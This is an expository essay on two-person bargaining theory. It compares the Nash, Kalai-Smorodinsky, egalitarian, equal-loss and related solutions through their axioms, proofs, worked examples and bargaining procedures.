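The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each player's ideal payoff, even though the other player would hardly ever accept the agreement that delivers it. Defenders of the Nash solution think that agreements nobody accepts should not affect the outcome. Example B supports their view, because player 1's new agreements leave the Nash solution at (1, 1) but lower player 2's payoff by a third of a unit under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Steinerberger (2026) proves in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* that the two solutions are never further apart than in this example, once both ideal payoffs are rescaled to 1. Steinerberger thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives no weight to player 2's strong position here and the Nash solution perhaps gives it too much.

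### Independence and Nash's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares a feasible set *T* with a smaller set *S* inside it that has the same disagreement point. If the solution of *T* is still available in *S*, it must also be the solution of *S*:

if *S* ⊆ *T* and *F*(*T*) is in *S*, then *F*(*S*) = *F*(*T*).

It follows that when new agreements become available, the outcome either stays where it was or moves to one of the new ones.

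Nash defended the axiom by imagining two people who agree on which bargain would be fair if they could choose from *T*. If *S* contains that bargain, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue anything outside *S*. The promise reduces their problem to *S*, so *S* should have the same solution. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives the simpler rationale that alternatives nobody considers fair should not affect the outcome.

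The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates the axiom in the enlarged problem of Example B, where it selects (4/3, 2/3). Suppose every agreement that gives player 1 more than 4/3 becomes unavailable. The selected agreement is still available, but player 1's ideal payoff drops from 2 to 4/3, so the rule now selects (8/7, 6/7). Player 1 gets about 0.19 less, even though the rule had not selected any of the removed agreements.

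Nash proved that only the Nash solution satisfies independence together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. It satisfies independence because the agreement with the largest product still has the largest product when other agreements are removed.

To see that no other rule will do, take any rule that satisfies the four axioms and any problem *S*. Set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and choose the units so that the Nash solution of *S* is (1, 1), with a product of 1. Then no agreement in *S* has payoffs that add up to more than 2. If there were one, say (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* above zero, the players could mix it with (1, 1), giving it a small probability *ε*. The product would be

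(1 + *εa*)(1 + *εb*) = 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*,

which exceeds 1 when *ε* is small enough. So *S* lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. Now enclose *S* in a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side on this line. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the rule selects (1, 1) in the square. Removing everything outside *S* leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence the rule selects it in *S* too. Scale invariance carries the result back to the original units.

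A shorter list of axioms also singles out the Nash solution. *Midpoint domination* requires that each player get at least half of their largest possible gain, the least they could expect from tossing a coin for the right to dictate the agreement. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, recalls Moulin's 1983 proof that only the Nash solution satisfies midpoint domination and independence.

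No rule can satisfy both Nash's four axioms and individual monotonicity, because together they give two different solutions to the enlarged problem in Example B.

The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is symmetric, so its solution is (1, 1). Removing every agreement that gives player 2 more than 1 leaves the enlarged problem of Example B. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence implies that it is the solution to this problem too.

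The proof that singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses monotonicity to reach (4/3, 2/3) instead. It halves player 1's numbers, then starts from a smaller symmetric problem whose solution is (2/3, 2/3).

Both arguments rely on an even split in a symmetric problem, but the players' utilities are weighted differently in each. In the triangle, a unit of player 1's utility counts as much as a unit of player 2's, while in the smaller problem it counts half as much. Scale invariance allows both weightings. The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, so it can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

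### Unchosen options as bargaining chips

The cut that turns the triangle into Example B removes only agreements that favour player 2, the kind of case behind Luce and Raiffa's criticism of independence. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) quotes William Thomson's 1994 question about a player who loses options: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" In an example from *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation*, the Nash solution is (5, 50). Removing every agreement that gives player 2 more than 50 halves player 2's best payoff but leaves the solution unchanged. Player 2 could reasonably claim more before the cut than after it.

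The objection is more persuasive if we think of one-sided agreements as bargaining chips. Nobody expects to sign them, but a player can offer to drop them in return for something. In the triangle, player 1 can offer to stop pressing for (2, 0) if player 2 stops pressing for (0, 2). After the cut, player 2 has much less to give up in exchange. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution closely matches this reasoning. It selects (1, 1) in the triangle, moves to (4/3, 2/3) when player 2 loses the one-sided agreements, and returns to (1, 1) when player 1 loses theirs too, leaving only the unit square. The Nash solution is (1, 1) in all three cases. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, objects more generally that independence holds the outcome fixed even when the loss of options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

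A defender of Nash can reply that dropping (2, 0) is not a real concession, because player 1 could never have brought it about. Player 2 gets nothing from it and so loses nothing by refusing. An agreement such as (1.8, 0.2) is harder to dismiss, since player 2 would prefer it to disagreement. But wanting it badly does not give player 1 a way to make player 2 accept it.

Another reply is that independence makes the outcome less sensitive to how someone draws up the list of possible agreements. If agreements that nobody signs can affect the outcome, each side has a reason to make extravagant proposals, and the arbitrator has to decide which are genuine before dividing anything. Under independence, leaving out a few far-fetched agreements doesn't change the outcome as long as the list still includes the one that would have been chosen. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't help a player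 who has lost options that were certainly genuine.

Nash's defence does not answer the objection. In it, two people agree on a fair bargain when all of *T* is available to them, then promise to ignore the options outside *S*. People who only ever had *S* have not made that judgement, and without the other options they might consider a different bargain fair.

### Whether the rule is about fairness

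Nash called the outcomes "fair bargains", but he assumed that the bargainers were highly rational, and he described symmetry as equal bargaining skill rather than impartiality. Ken Binmore wrote in a 1992 textbook that some authors misunderstand Nash's motives and treat his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration, but that other sets of axioms do make sense in that role. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* quotes this passage and agrees with it about the axioms. Independence may be a good test of whether one person's choices are consistent, but it is hard to see why a fair arbitrator must obey it. However, Mariotti argues that the Nash *solution* is fair for a different reason.

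The reason is the *Suppes-Sen principle*, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. An impartial judge should regard an outcome and its mirror image, in which the two players have swapped payoffs, as equally good. So if some feasible agreement is better for both players than the mirror image, the original outcome is unjust. The principle is weak enough for both utilitarians and egalitarians to accept, but it requires the players' utilities to be on a common scale.

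Suppose that one unit of player 1's utility is worth 0.7 units of player 2's. On player 2's scale, the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome in the enlarged problem of Example B is (0.93, 0.67) and the Nash outcome is (0.7, 1). Swapping the players' payoffs in the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome gives (0.67, 0.93), which is worse for both players than the Nash outcome. One could therefore defend the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome only by claiming that player 1 in particular should come out ahead.

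Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never violates the principle. The Nash solution satisfies it because swapping two payoffs doesn't change their product. An agreement better for both players than the mirror image of the Nash agreement would therefore have a larger product than the Nash agreement, which already has the largest possible product. Any other rule sometimes selects an agreement *s* with a smaller product. Shrinking both Nash payoffs by the same factor until their product equals that of *s* gives a pair of payoffs *t*. Because the products are equal, we can choose units that make *t* the mirror image of *s*. A scale-invariant rule still selects *s* in those units, where *s* is unjust because the Nash agreement is better than *t* for both players.

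Like the argument from minimal equity for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Mariotti's argument uses a common utility scale to defend a rule that doesn't depend on how utilities are scaled. In both, the arbitrator doesn't know the correct comparison between the players' utilities and wants an agreement that satisfies a principle whichever comparison is correct. The arguments lead to different rules because they use different principles. Mariotti's uses the Suppes-Sen principle, which has wider support than minimal equity, and this favours his version. But requiring the principle to hold under every possible comparison is demanding. In Example B, the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome violates the principle only if a unit of player 1's utility is worth between one half and three quarters of a unit of player 2's. An arbitrator who is confident that the true figure lies outside this range has no reason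 here to prefer the Nash outcome.

Mariotti also limits the argument to cases where the disagreement point may legitimately affect what is just and information about utilities is enough to decide. Within those limits, the argument answers Binmore because it doesn't use independence. It also works when the players can't use lotteries. Mariotti adds that by 1993 Gauthier seemed to regard the Nash solution as the better candidate for a rule that is both rational and fair. Gauthier's 2013 retrospect, however, favours proportionate gains.

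### Procedures that lead to each rule

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player acts independently. If bargainers who pursue their own interests end up at the Nash solution, there is some reason to think that the options they don't choose have no effect on the outcome.

In the demand game that Nash published in 1953, both players name a payoff at the same time. They get what they named if the demands are compatible, and their disagreement payoffs otherwise. These rules alone do little to narrow down the outcome. For example, if player 2 demands only 0.2 in the enlarged problem of Example B, player 1 does best to demand 1.8, and then neither has a reason to change. Nash therefore supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let *h* be the probability that the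 demands *u*₁ and *u*₂ are compatible. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, player 1 wants to maximise *u*₁*h* and player 2 wants to maximise *u*₂*h*. Each takes the other's demand as given, so the pair of demands that maximises *u*₁*u*₂*h* is best for both. As the uncertainty disappears, this pair approaches the Nash solution.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied players who take turns making offers. In one of their models the players want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome of each model approaches the Nash solution, given a suitable choice of utilities and disagreement point. (The case for weights that reflect unequal impatience comes later.)

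The version with breakdown is easy to follow. Suppose that the talks collapse with probability *q* after each refusal, leaving both players with 0. Player 1 always proposes *x* and player 2 always proposes *y*, and each offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal:

*x*₂ = (1 − *q*)*y*₂ and *y*₁ = (1 − *q*)*x*₁.

It follows that *x*₁*x*₂ = *y*₁*y*₂. The two proposals have the same product and lie on either side of the agreement where the product is largest, and they converge to it as *q* shrinks. In the enlarged problem of Example B, a 10% risk of breakdown leads player 1 to propose (1.1, 0.9) and player 2 to propose (0.99, 1). With a 1% risk, player 1 proposes (1.01, 0.99). The calculation doesn't use the agreement (2, 0). This supports the reply to the bargaining-chip objection, because player 1's wish for an extreme agreement doesn't make refusing any worse for player 2.

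In Eric van Damme's 1986 game, the players propose rules instead of payoffs. Suppose that player 1 proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and player 2 the Nash solution. In the enlarged problem of Example B, player 1 then claims 4/3 and player 2 claims 1, which they cannot both have. The procedure removes all agreements that give a player more than that player has just claimed, and applies both rules to the rest. Player 1's claim falls to 8/7, then to 16/15, and keeps falling towards 1. Player 2's claim stays at 1 because the procedure never removes the Nash agreement and, by independence, removing other agreements does not change the Nash solution. Van Damme showed that proposing the Nash solution is an equilibrium. But a procedure that keeps removing agreements will naturally favour a rule with this independence property.

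Other procedures lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Hervé Moulin's game of 1984, the players first bid for the right to propose an agreement, each bid being a probability. The higher bidder then makes a proposal. If the other player refuses it, then with a probability equal to the winning bid that player chooses any agreement they like, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. A player who wins with a bid of 0.6 therefore has to offer the other player 60% of their ideal payoff. In the enlarged problem of Example B, player 1 could win with this bid and keep 1.4, which is 70% of their own ideal payoff. Player 2 would rather outbid player 1 than accept 0.6. The bids rise to 2/3, where both players are indifferent between proposing and responding, and the outcome is (4/3, 2/3).

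Player 1's extreme agreement matters in Moulin's game because player 1 has a real chance of getting it, whereas in the game of alternating offers player 2 can always refuse it. Whether one-sided options help a player therefore depends on the procedure, and a rule isn't justified just because some procedure leads to it. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) lists many procedures for the Nash solution and several for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, including one that Anbarci and Boyd based on Nash's demand game in 2011. Works by Miyagawa (2002) and Hagiwara (2020) appear on both lists. Alternating offers resemble ordinary haggling more than Moulin's auction does, which supports the Nash solution as a prediction. But an arbitrator who can impose a procedure still has to decide whether the players ought to have a veto or a chance to dictate.

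### Joining or replacing the two rules

As a compromise, Rachmilevitch considers guaranteeing each player at least the smaller of their payoffs under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the enlarged problem of Example B, this allows any agreement on the boundary between (1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3). However, the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies both the guarantee and independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies both the guarantee and individual monotonicity. An arbitrator who prefers a rule between the two solutions therefore has to give up both axioms.

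Some rules fall in between. Steinerberger discusses one of Raiffa's, in which the players move up from the disagreement point in tiny steps, dividing the gain from each step in proportion to the most each could still gain. In Example B it gives about (1.2, 0.8). Another rule selects the boundary point whose line to the disagreement point cuts the feasible set into two equal areas. In Example B that point is (1.25, 0.75).

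Rachmilevitch also describes a family of rules that Joel Sobel introduced in 2001. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the fractions of their ideal gains that the players receive, each rule maximises

(½*x*₁^*a* + ½*x*₂^*a*)^(1/*a*), with *a* at most 1.

As *a* approaches 0, the rule approaches the Nash solution. As *a* falls without limit, only the smaller fraction counts, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When *a* is 1, the rule maximises the sum of the fractions, which is the *relative utilitarian solution*. On this view, the rules differ in how much extra weight they give to the player with the smaller fraction.

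Nakamura connects the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions by weakening independence. The weaker axiom applies only if the players' maximum payoffs are equal to each other both before and after options are removed, so the outcome may change when only one player loses their best agreements. Combined with standard axioms, it gives a class of rules that score agreements by weighted products of the players' fractions. These rules work like an arbitrator who consults several experts. Each expert considers a range of weights and reports an agreement's lowest score under any of them, and the arbitrator takes the highest report as the agreement's score. If there is only one expert, who considers only equal weights, the result is the Nash solution. If that expert instead considers every possible weighting, they report the smaller of the two fractions, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Nakamura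 finds the weaker axiom convincing when the outcome ought to reflect bargaining power. If there is an independent standard of welfare, the criticism of independence no longer holds, and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom.

Peitler rejects both rules as irrational. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both rules prescribe a coin toss and rank it above giving the item to either person. But someone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice values a coin toss at the average of its two results, so they can't prefer it to both. Peitler adds that both rules would still recommend the toss if it might destroy the item, as long as the item had any chance of surviving.

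If people value having had a chance, Peitler replies, then a public coin toss is a different outcome from a secret one, and the players' utilities should already include the difference. This does not fully answer those who think equal chances are fair whether or not anyone values them, but even they would find it hard to defend a 99% risk of destroying the item.

Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian solution instead. It follows from Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, independence restricted to problems with the same ideal point, and two conditions that together ensure that randomising neither helps nor harms. It selects the same agreement as the Nash solution in the enlarged problems of Examples A and B, so it too violates individual monotonicity.

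The relative utilitarian solution also has serious defects. When two people divide a dollar that both value linearly, it treats every division as equally good, including those that give one person everything. Steinerberger considers a problem in which the players can reach (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny amount. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both close to an even split, but the relative utilitarian solution is (1, *ε*).

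The relative utilitarian solution also responds perversely to extreme options. Let the feasible set be the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9), (1, 0.6) and (1, 0), and suppose (2, 0) is then added. Player 1's ideal payoff doubles, so each unit of their utility counts for half as much in the sum. The relative utilitarian solution moves from (1, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.9), which halves player 1's payoff even though the new option is not chosen. The Nash solution stays at (1, 0.6), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises player 1's payoff from 0.75 to 1.09. An arbitrator might think the new option should help player 1 or make no difference, but it is hard to see why it should hurt them.

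## The case for equal gains

One view of fairness, simpler than those behind the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, is that two people who need each other's consent should gain the same amount from an agreement, and that nothing else matters. Neither solution depends on whether one player gains more than the other.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, takes a view of this kind. His subject is cooperation between agents who live too far apart to communicate or to affect each other, but whose choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such agents would have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it, so Treutlein looked through bargaining theory for a candidate. He describes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as resting on the idea that a player with a better ideal point should end up better off, and he rejects that idea.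 For him, fairness between two players means "splitting the gains from trade equally or according to differences in power". (He has another objection, about players who share the same goals, which needs at least three players.)

Treutlein adds that equal splitting makes sense only with *transferable utility*, where players can give each other something, such as money, that every player values linearly. His distant agents have no such currency, so he doesn't recommend equal gains for them. He leans towards the Nash solution because its axioms are plausible enough for many agents to arrive at it independently.

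The objection rests on an intuition about fairness, with no argument for it. It counts against proportional shares but not against individual monotonicity, since a rule of equal gains is also individually monotonic.

His concession about transferable utility is too strong in one respect, because an arbitrator might judge that two patients would benefit equally from a treatment even though neither could pass the benefit to the other. It is also too weak, because being able to exchange dollars doesn't prove that a dollar matters equally to both people.

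### A rule under which nobody loses from new options

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gave equal gains their axiomatic basis. The central axiom is strong monotonicity. For two problems *S* and *T* with the same disagreement point, it requires that

if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *F*ᵢ(*S*) ≤ *F*ᵢ(*T*) for every player *i*.

Strong monotonicity applies whatever happens to the ideal payoffs, so any rule that satisfies it also satisfies individual monotonicity. The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity because it picks the last feasible point on the 45-degree line from the disagreement point. When the feasible set grows, the line stays fixed and that point cannot move inwards, so neither player's payoff falls.

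Kıbrıs presents a version of Kalai's theorem in which only the egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and two weak conditions. *Weak Pareto optimality* rules out an agreement if another would make both players better off. *Translation invariance* means that adding a constant to a player's utilities adds the same constant to that player's payoff. This makes the zero of each utility scale irrelevant, but not the unit. The proof starts with any two-person problem *S* and any rule that satisfies the four axioms.

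1. Set the disagreement point to (0, 0), and let (*e*, *e*) be the egalitarian solution of *S*.
2. Take the square with corners (0, 0), (*e*, 0), (0, *e*) and (*e*, *e*). It lies inside *S* because players can always lower their payoffs. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the rule selects (*e*, *e*) in the square.
3. Enlarge the square to *S*. By strong monotonicity, each player must still get at least *e*.
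4. If (*e*, *e*) is Pareto optimal in *S*, no other agreement gives both players that much, so the rule selects it.

The remaining case is when the egalitarian solution isn't Pareto optimal. Suppose the players can reach every pair of payoffs up to (2, 1), so the egalitarian solution is (1, 1), but the rule gives player 1 a payoff of 1.5. Add the agreement (1.25, 1.25). It is both egalitarian and Pareto optimal in the larger problem, so by the steps above the rule must select it. But then player 1's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25 even though the feasible set has grown. So the rule must select (1, 1) in the original problem, even though player 1 could get 2 without reducing player 2's payoff.

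No symmetric rule can avoid this kind of waste and also satisfy strong monotonicity. A Pareto optimal rule selects (2, 1) in the rectangle. If the rectangle expands to the convex hull of (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), a symmetric, Pareto optimal rule must select (1.5, 1.5), so player 1 loses half a unit.

*Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) discusses a modified rule that gives up strong monotonicity to avoid the waste. It first equalises the gains, then increases either player's gain as far as possible without reducing the other's. With two players, this rule still satisfies individual monotonicity. A player gets more than the equal gain only when the other already has their ideal payoff. If the feasible set grows but that ideal payoff stays the same, the other player still can't get more than that, so the first player keeps the extra.

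The modified rule is symmetric, Pareto optimal and individually monotonic. Of the four axioms that single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it violates only scale invariance. Individual monotonicity therefore gives us no reason to prefer equal fractions to equal gains, and anyone who wants to rule out equal gains has to defend scale invariance.

### What it costs to give up scale invariance

In the original tariff negotiation, where the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, equal gains give a tariff of one half. Kıbrıs also considers the case where the Union's utility is 2(1 − *t*). Equal gains then require 2(1 − *t*) = *t*, which gives a tariff of two thirds. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions leave the tariff at one half.

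The change in the tariff is reasonable if the numbers measure benefit, but not if they represent only the Union's preferences. If they measure benefit, the Union now gains twice as much from each cut in the tariff, so it needs a smaller cut to match the candidate's gain, and equal gains therefore gives a worse tariff to the side that cares more about it.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces much of the disagreement between bargaining theorists to whether they read utilities as having arbitrary units or a common scale. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat the units as arbitrary, while the egalitarian solution assumes a common scale, such as willingness to pay for a share of some resource. If there is a common scale, scale invariance discards information. Peitler points out that it would require an arbitrator to treat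 two people who value an item at different sums as if both valued it at $50.

An arbitrator who can compare utilities but doesn't think equal gains are fair can use a *proportional solution*, which keeps the players' gains in a fixed ratio, such as two to one, in every problem. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states a version of Kalai's theorem, improved by Roth, in which only the proportional solutions satisfy both rival axioms, individual monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, along with three milder conditions: both players gain something, doubling everyone's utilities doubles the outcome, and small changes in the feasible set don't make the outcome jump. Carvalho shows that the last condition isn't needed when the boundary has no stretch along which one player's payoff changes and the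 other's does not. So a person who finds both the Kalai-Smorodinsky axiom and the Nash axiom convincing has a strong reason to compare utilities. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the link between monotonicity and equal gains to games in which groups of players can cooperate separately.

Proportional solutions also make the timing of negotiations unimportant. Suppose the players in Example A settle the original problem at (0.75, 0.75) and keep that as their disagreement point when the new agreements arrive. The remaining gains form a small triangle, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose the middle of its outer edge, about (0.79, 0.76). Without the earlier settlement, the Nash solution would have been (1, 0.7) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (0.769, 0.769). Under the Nash solution, player 2 therefore wants to settle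 early and player 1 wants to wait. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their preferences are reversed. The egalitarian solution is (0.769, 0.769) whether or not they settled first.

Kalai made this property an axiom, and Rachmilevitch uses a related one. Suppose two players don't yet know whether further agreements will become possible. They want an interim contract that protects them both if talks collapse before they find out, but neither will sign one that could weaken their position later. Requiring that such a contract always exist, together with mild conditions, leaves only the proportional solutions. This practical argument for equal gains doesn't assume that equality is valuable in itself, but it supports any other fixed ratio just as well.

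### Why should player 2 lose in Example B?

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, player 2 in Example B loses a third of their payoff because player 1 gained an option. Player 2 can object that the old agreement (1, 1) is still available and that all the new Pareto optimal agreements are worse for them. This objection compares player 2's payoff only with what they got before, so it requires no comparison between people. The egalitarian solution avoids the objection by staying at (1, 1).

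Player 1 can reply that the new option is a bargaining chip. Ritz (1985) supports this kind of reply in *An Equal Sacrifice Solution to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, which holds that once both sides agree on what is feasible, a player may legitimately use any feasible outcome as an argument.

A defender of proportional shares can also question the baseline. In the original problem both players could have their ideal payoffs at once, so neither had to give way. Player 2 got 1 because that took nothing from player 1, which doesn't establish that player 2 is entitled to 1 when it does take something from player 1. This reply has some force, and Example A is a better case for the complaint, because there the players already had to compromise before the change. But the reply shows only that (1, 1) might be unfair in the new problem. It doesn't explain why player 1 should get twice as much as player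 2, and on a common scale it is hard to justify this without assuming that people deserve more when they could have had more.

The protection that equal gains give player 2 in this example depends partly on the units. Suppose that a unit of player 1's utility is worth half a unit of player 2's. The egalitarian solution then starts at (1, 0.5), although player 2 could have 1 without player 1 losing anything, and moves to (4/3, 2/3). Player 2 gains from the change only because the rule wasted half a unit of player 2's utility before it. The modified rule that avoids this waste starts at (1, 1), and player 2 loses a third, as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

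By Kalai's theorem, a symmetric and weakly Pareto optimal rule must compare the players' utilities to guarantee that player 2 never has such a complaint. Without symmetry, a rule can avoid both utility comparisons and losses, but Kıbrıs's examples are dictatorial rules, which always give the same player their ideal payoff.

Equal gains can also seem unfair to the player who has more to gain. Let the feasible set be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), with both players' utilities on a common scale. The egalitarian solution gives each player 0.91, which is 91% of player 2's ideal payoff and 9% of player 1's. Han and colleagues make this objection about their North Dakota data, where reducing the error equally for both groups would achieve nearly all of the possible improvement for white workers but leave most of it unrealised for non-white workers.

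Being able to compare people's gains is necessary for equalising them, but it isn't a reason to equalise them rather than maximise their total. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, notes that such comparisons can serve either purpose. Peitler argues that when the units are meaningful, scale invariance should be dropped and independence of irrelevant alternatives can be restored in full. This leads to the utilitarian solution, the agreement with the largest sum of utilities, which is (10, 0) in the triangle. In Example A, where both ideal payoffs are 1, it matches the relative utilitarian solution, so player 2 loses under it too.

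### Transferable utility

When players can make payments freely, most of these disagreements vanish. Suppose that both value money linearly, that a dollar adds one unit to either player's utility, and that nothing limits the payments between them. Let *V* be the largest total utility that any agreement produces. Since payments can divide this total in any way, the Pareto optimal agreements are the pairs with

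*u*₁ + *u*₂ = *V*.

The surplus, *s* = *V* − *d*₁ − *d*₂, is what agreement adds to the disagreement payoffs. Player 1 does best when player 2 gets only *d*₂, so player 1's ideal payoff is *V* − *d*₂ = *d*₁ + *s*. Likewise, player 2's ideal payoff is *d*₂ + *s*, so each player can gain at most *s*. If player 1's gain is *g*, player 2's gain is *s* − *g*.

- The egalitarian solution requires *g* = *s* − *g*.
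- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires *g*/*s* = (*s* − *g*)/*s*, which is the same condition.
- The Nash solution maximises *g*(*s* − *g*). The slope of this product is *s* − 2*g*, which is zero at the same point.

In every case *g* = *s*/2, and each player gets

*u*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *s*/2.

If the numbers in Nash's barter were dollars, and Bill and Jack had money, Bill would trade the book for the pen, toy and knife. The trade would gain Bill $18 and leave Jack no better or worse off, so Bill would pay Jack half of that, $9. All three rules give this payment.

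With free payments, new options can't lower *V*, and each player gets half of any increase, so nobody loses. In Example A, the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7, and each player's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85. In Example B, player 1's new option adds no outcome that payments couldn't already achieve, so the total stays at 2 and the players stay at (1, 1).

The rules agree only in a narrow range of cases. Two people with different amounts of wealth may value a dollar differently, and a poor person may be unable to make the necessary payment. The formula also takes the disagreement payoffs as given, and a weighted Nash solution would divide the surplus unequally.

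### Two housemates and the rent

Even with free payments, the dispute returns if we think the alternatives behind the feasible set should matter. Curello and Jindani (2025), in *A monotone solution to the problem of bargaining with transfers*, describe two housemates allocating two rooms and dividing the rent. Housemate 1 values room A at 6 and room B at 2, and housemate 2 values them at 4 and 2. Giving room A to housemate 1 produces payoffs of 6 and 2, a total of 8. The reverse allocation produces 2 and 4, a total of 6. Housemate 1 should therefore have room A and pay more of the rent, but the housemates still have to settle how much more.

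Because the housemates can divide the rent in any way, they can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to 8. If both payoffs are zero without an agreement, the three rules give each housemate 4, so housemate 1 pays 2. Curello and Jindani suggest that this division might be unreasonable, since it ignores how unequal the rooms are to the two people. Nash's model can't take the inequality into account because it includes only the payoffs that are feasible after payments.

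Their own rule starts from *claims*. A housemate's claim is the payoff from their favourite allocation before any payment, which is 6 for housemate 1 and 4 for housemate 2. Their joint claim is the largest total, 8. Each housemate gets the average of their own claim and what would remain of the joint claim if the other's claim were met in full:

housemate 1: (6 + (8 − 4))/2 = 5

housemate 2: (4 + (8 − 6))/2 = 3.

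Housemate 1 therefore pays 1 instead of 2. We can also reach this result another way. The two claims add up to 10, which is 2 more than the housemates have, so each gives up 1. With two players, the rule always works this way.

Curello and Jindani derive the rule from six axioms. The new one, *allocation monotonicity*, applies when a player's payoff from one alternative rises, either outright or at the other players' expense. The change must not hurt that player, and must help them if it affects the outcome. Dividing the total equally also satisfies this axiom, because such a change can't lower the total. It satisfies four of the other five axioms and fails only the *dummy property*, which requires that a player who gets zero in every Pareto optimal alternative also get zero under the rule. Allocation monotonicity therefore doesn't settle the choice between splits of 4–4 and 5–3.

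The dummy property is reasonable in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose a decision is worth 8 to housemate 1 and nothing to housemate 2. An equal division would make housemate 1 pay 4 for housemate 2's consent. If housemate 2 could otherwise refuse to share the house, the payment buys something valuable, but if housemate 2 never had the right to block the decision, it looks like extortion. The rule that Curello and Jindani propose treats both situations the same way because it has no disagreement point. Equal gains takes into account what each housemate would get without an agreement. For example, if they would toss a coin for the rooms, their disagreement payoffs are 4 and 3, and splitting the surplus of 1 equally gives them 4.5 and 3.5.

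The complaint from Example B arises again if the housemates find a second house with a different rent. When each house's rent is divided equally, the most that housemate 2 can get rises from 4 to 5, while housemate 1's claim stays at 6 and the joint claim at 8. The rule now gives them 4.5 and 3.5. They still rent the first house, but housemate 1 has lost half a unit because housemate 2 gained an option that neither will use. An equal division of the total would still have given them 4 each.

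### Equal gains or equal losses

Once we can compare utilities, the equal-loss solution is an obvious alternative to equal gains. It has both players fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. In the triangle with ideal payoffs of 10 and 1, it gives player 1 a payoff of 9.09 and player 2 only 0.09, while equal gains gives them 0.91 each.

Individual monotonicity doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the feasible set grows, player 2's ideal payoff stays the same and player 1 gets less under the equal-loss solution. Player 1's ideal payoff can't have fallen, so player 1's shortfall from it must have grown. Player 2's shortfall must have grown by the same amount, so both players are worse off than under the old agreement, which is impossible because that agreement is still available. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) uses restricted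 monotonicity as one of the axioms that characterise the two-person rule. In Example B, though, player 2 loses half a unit under the equal-loss solution, more than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Herrero and Marco Gil observed in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (1992) that the equal-loss solution can leave a player below the disagreement point. With two players, this can't happen if the ideal payoffs come only from agreements that leave nobody below that point. White workers in North Dakota did fall below it, because the analysis measured each group's loss from its own best model, even where that model served the other group worse than the baseline did. An equal-loss rule therefore has to limit which payoffs count as ideal.

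Ritz proposed a way to equalise sacrifices without comparing utilities. Under this rule, the feasible outcomes that one player would have preferred to the agreement cover the same area as those the other player would have preferred. Changing a player's unit of utility multiplies both areas by the same factor, so the agreement stays the same. In Example B it is (1.25, 0.75). However, area measures how many outcomes a player gives up, not how much better they were, so "sacrifice" means something different here.

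Each side in a negotiation can easily choose the principle that suits it. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* recounts Nalebuff's talks with a company about 2,000 times the size of his own. Buying ingredients through the larger company would save $5 million, which the two had to divide. The larger company pointed out that the money would be life-changing for Nalebuff's side and hardly noticeable on its own. It therefore asked for 80%, or $4 million, so that both sides would gain about the same utility.

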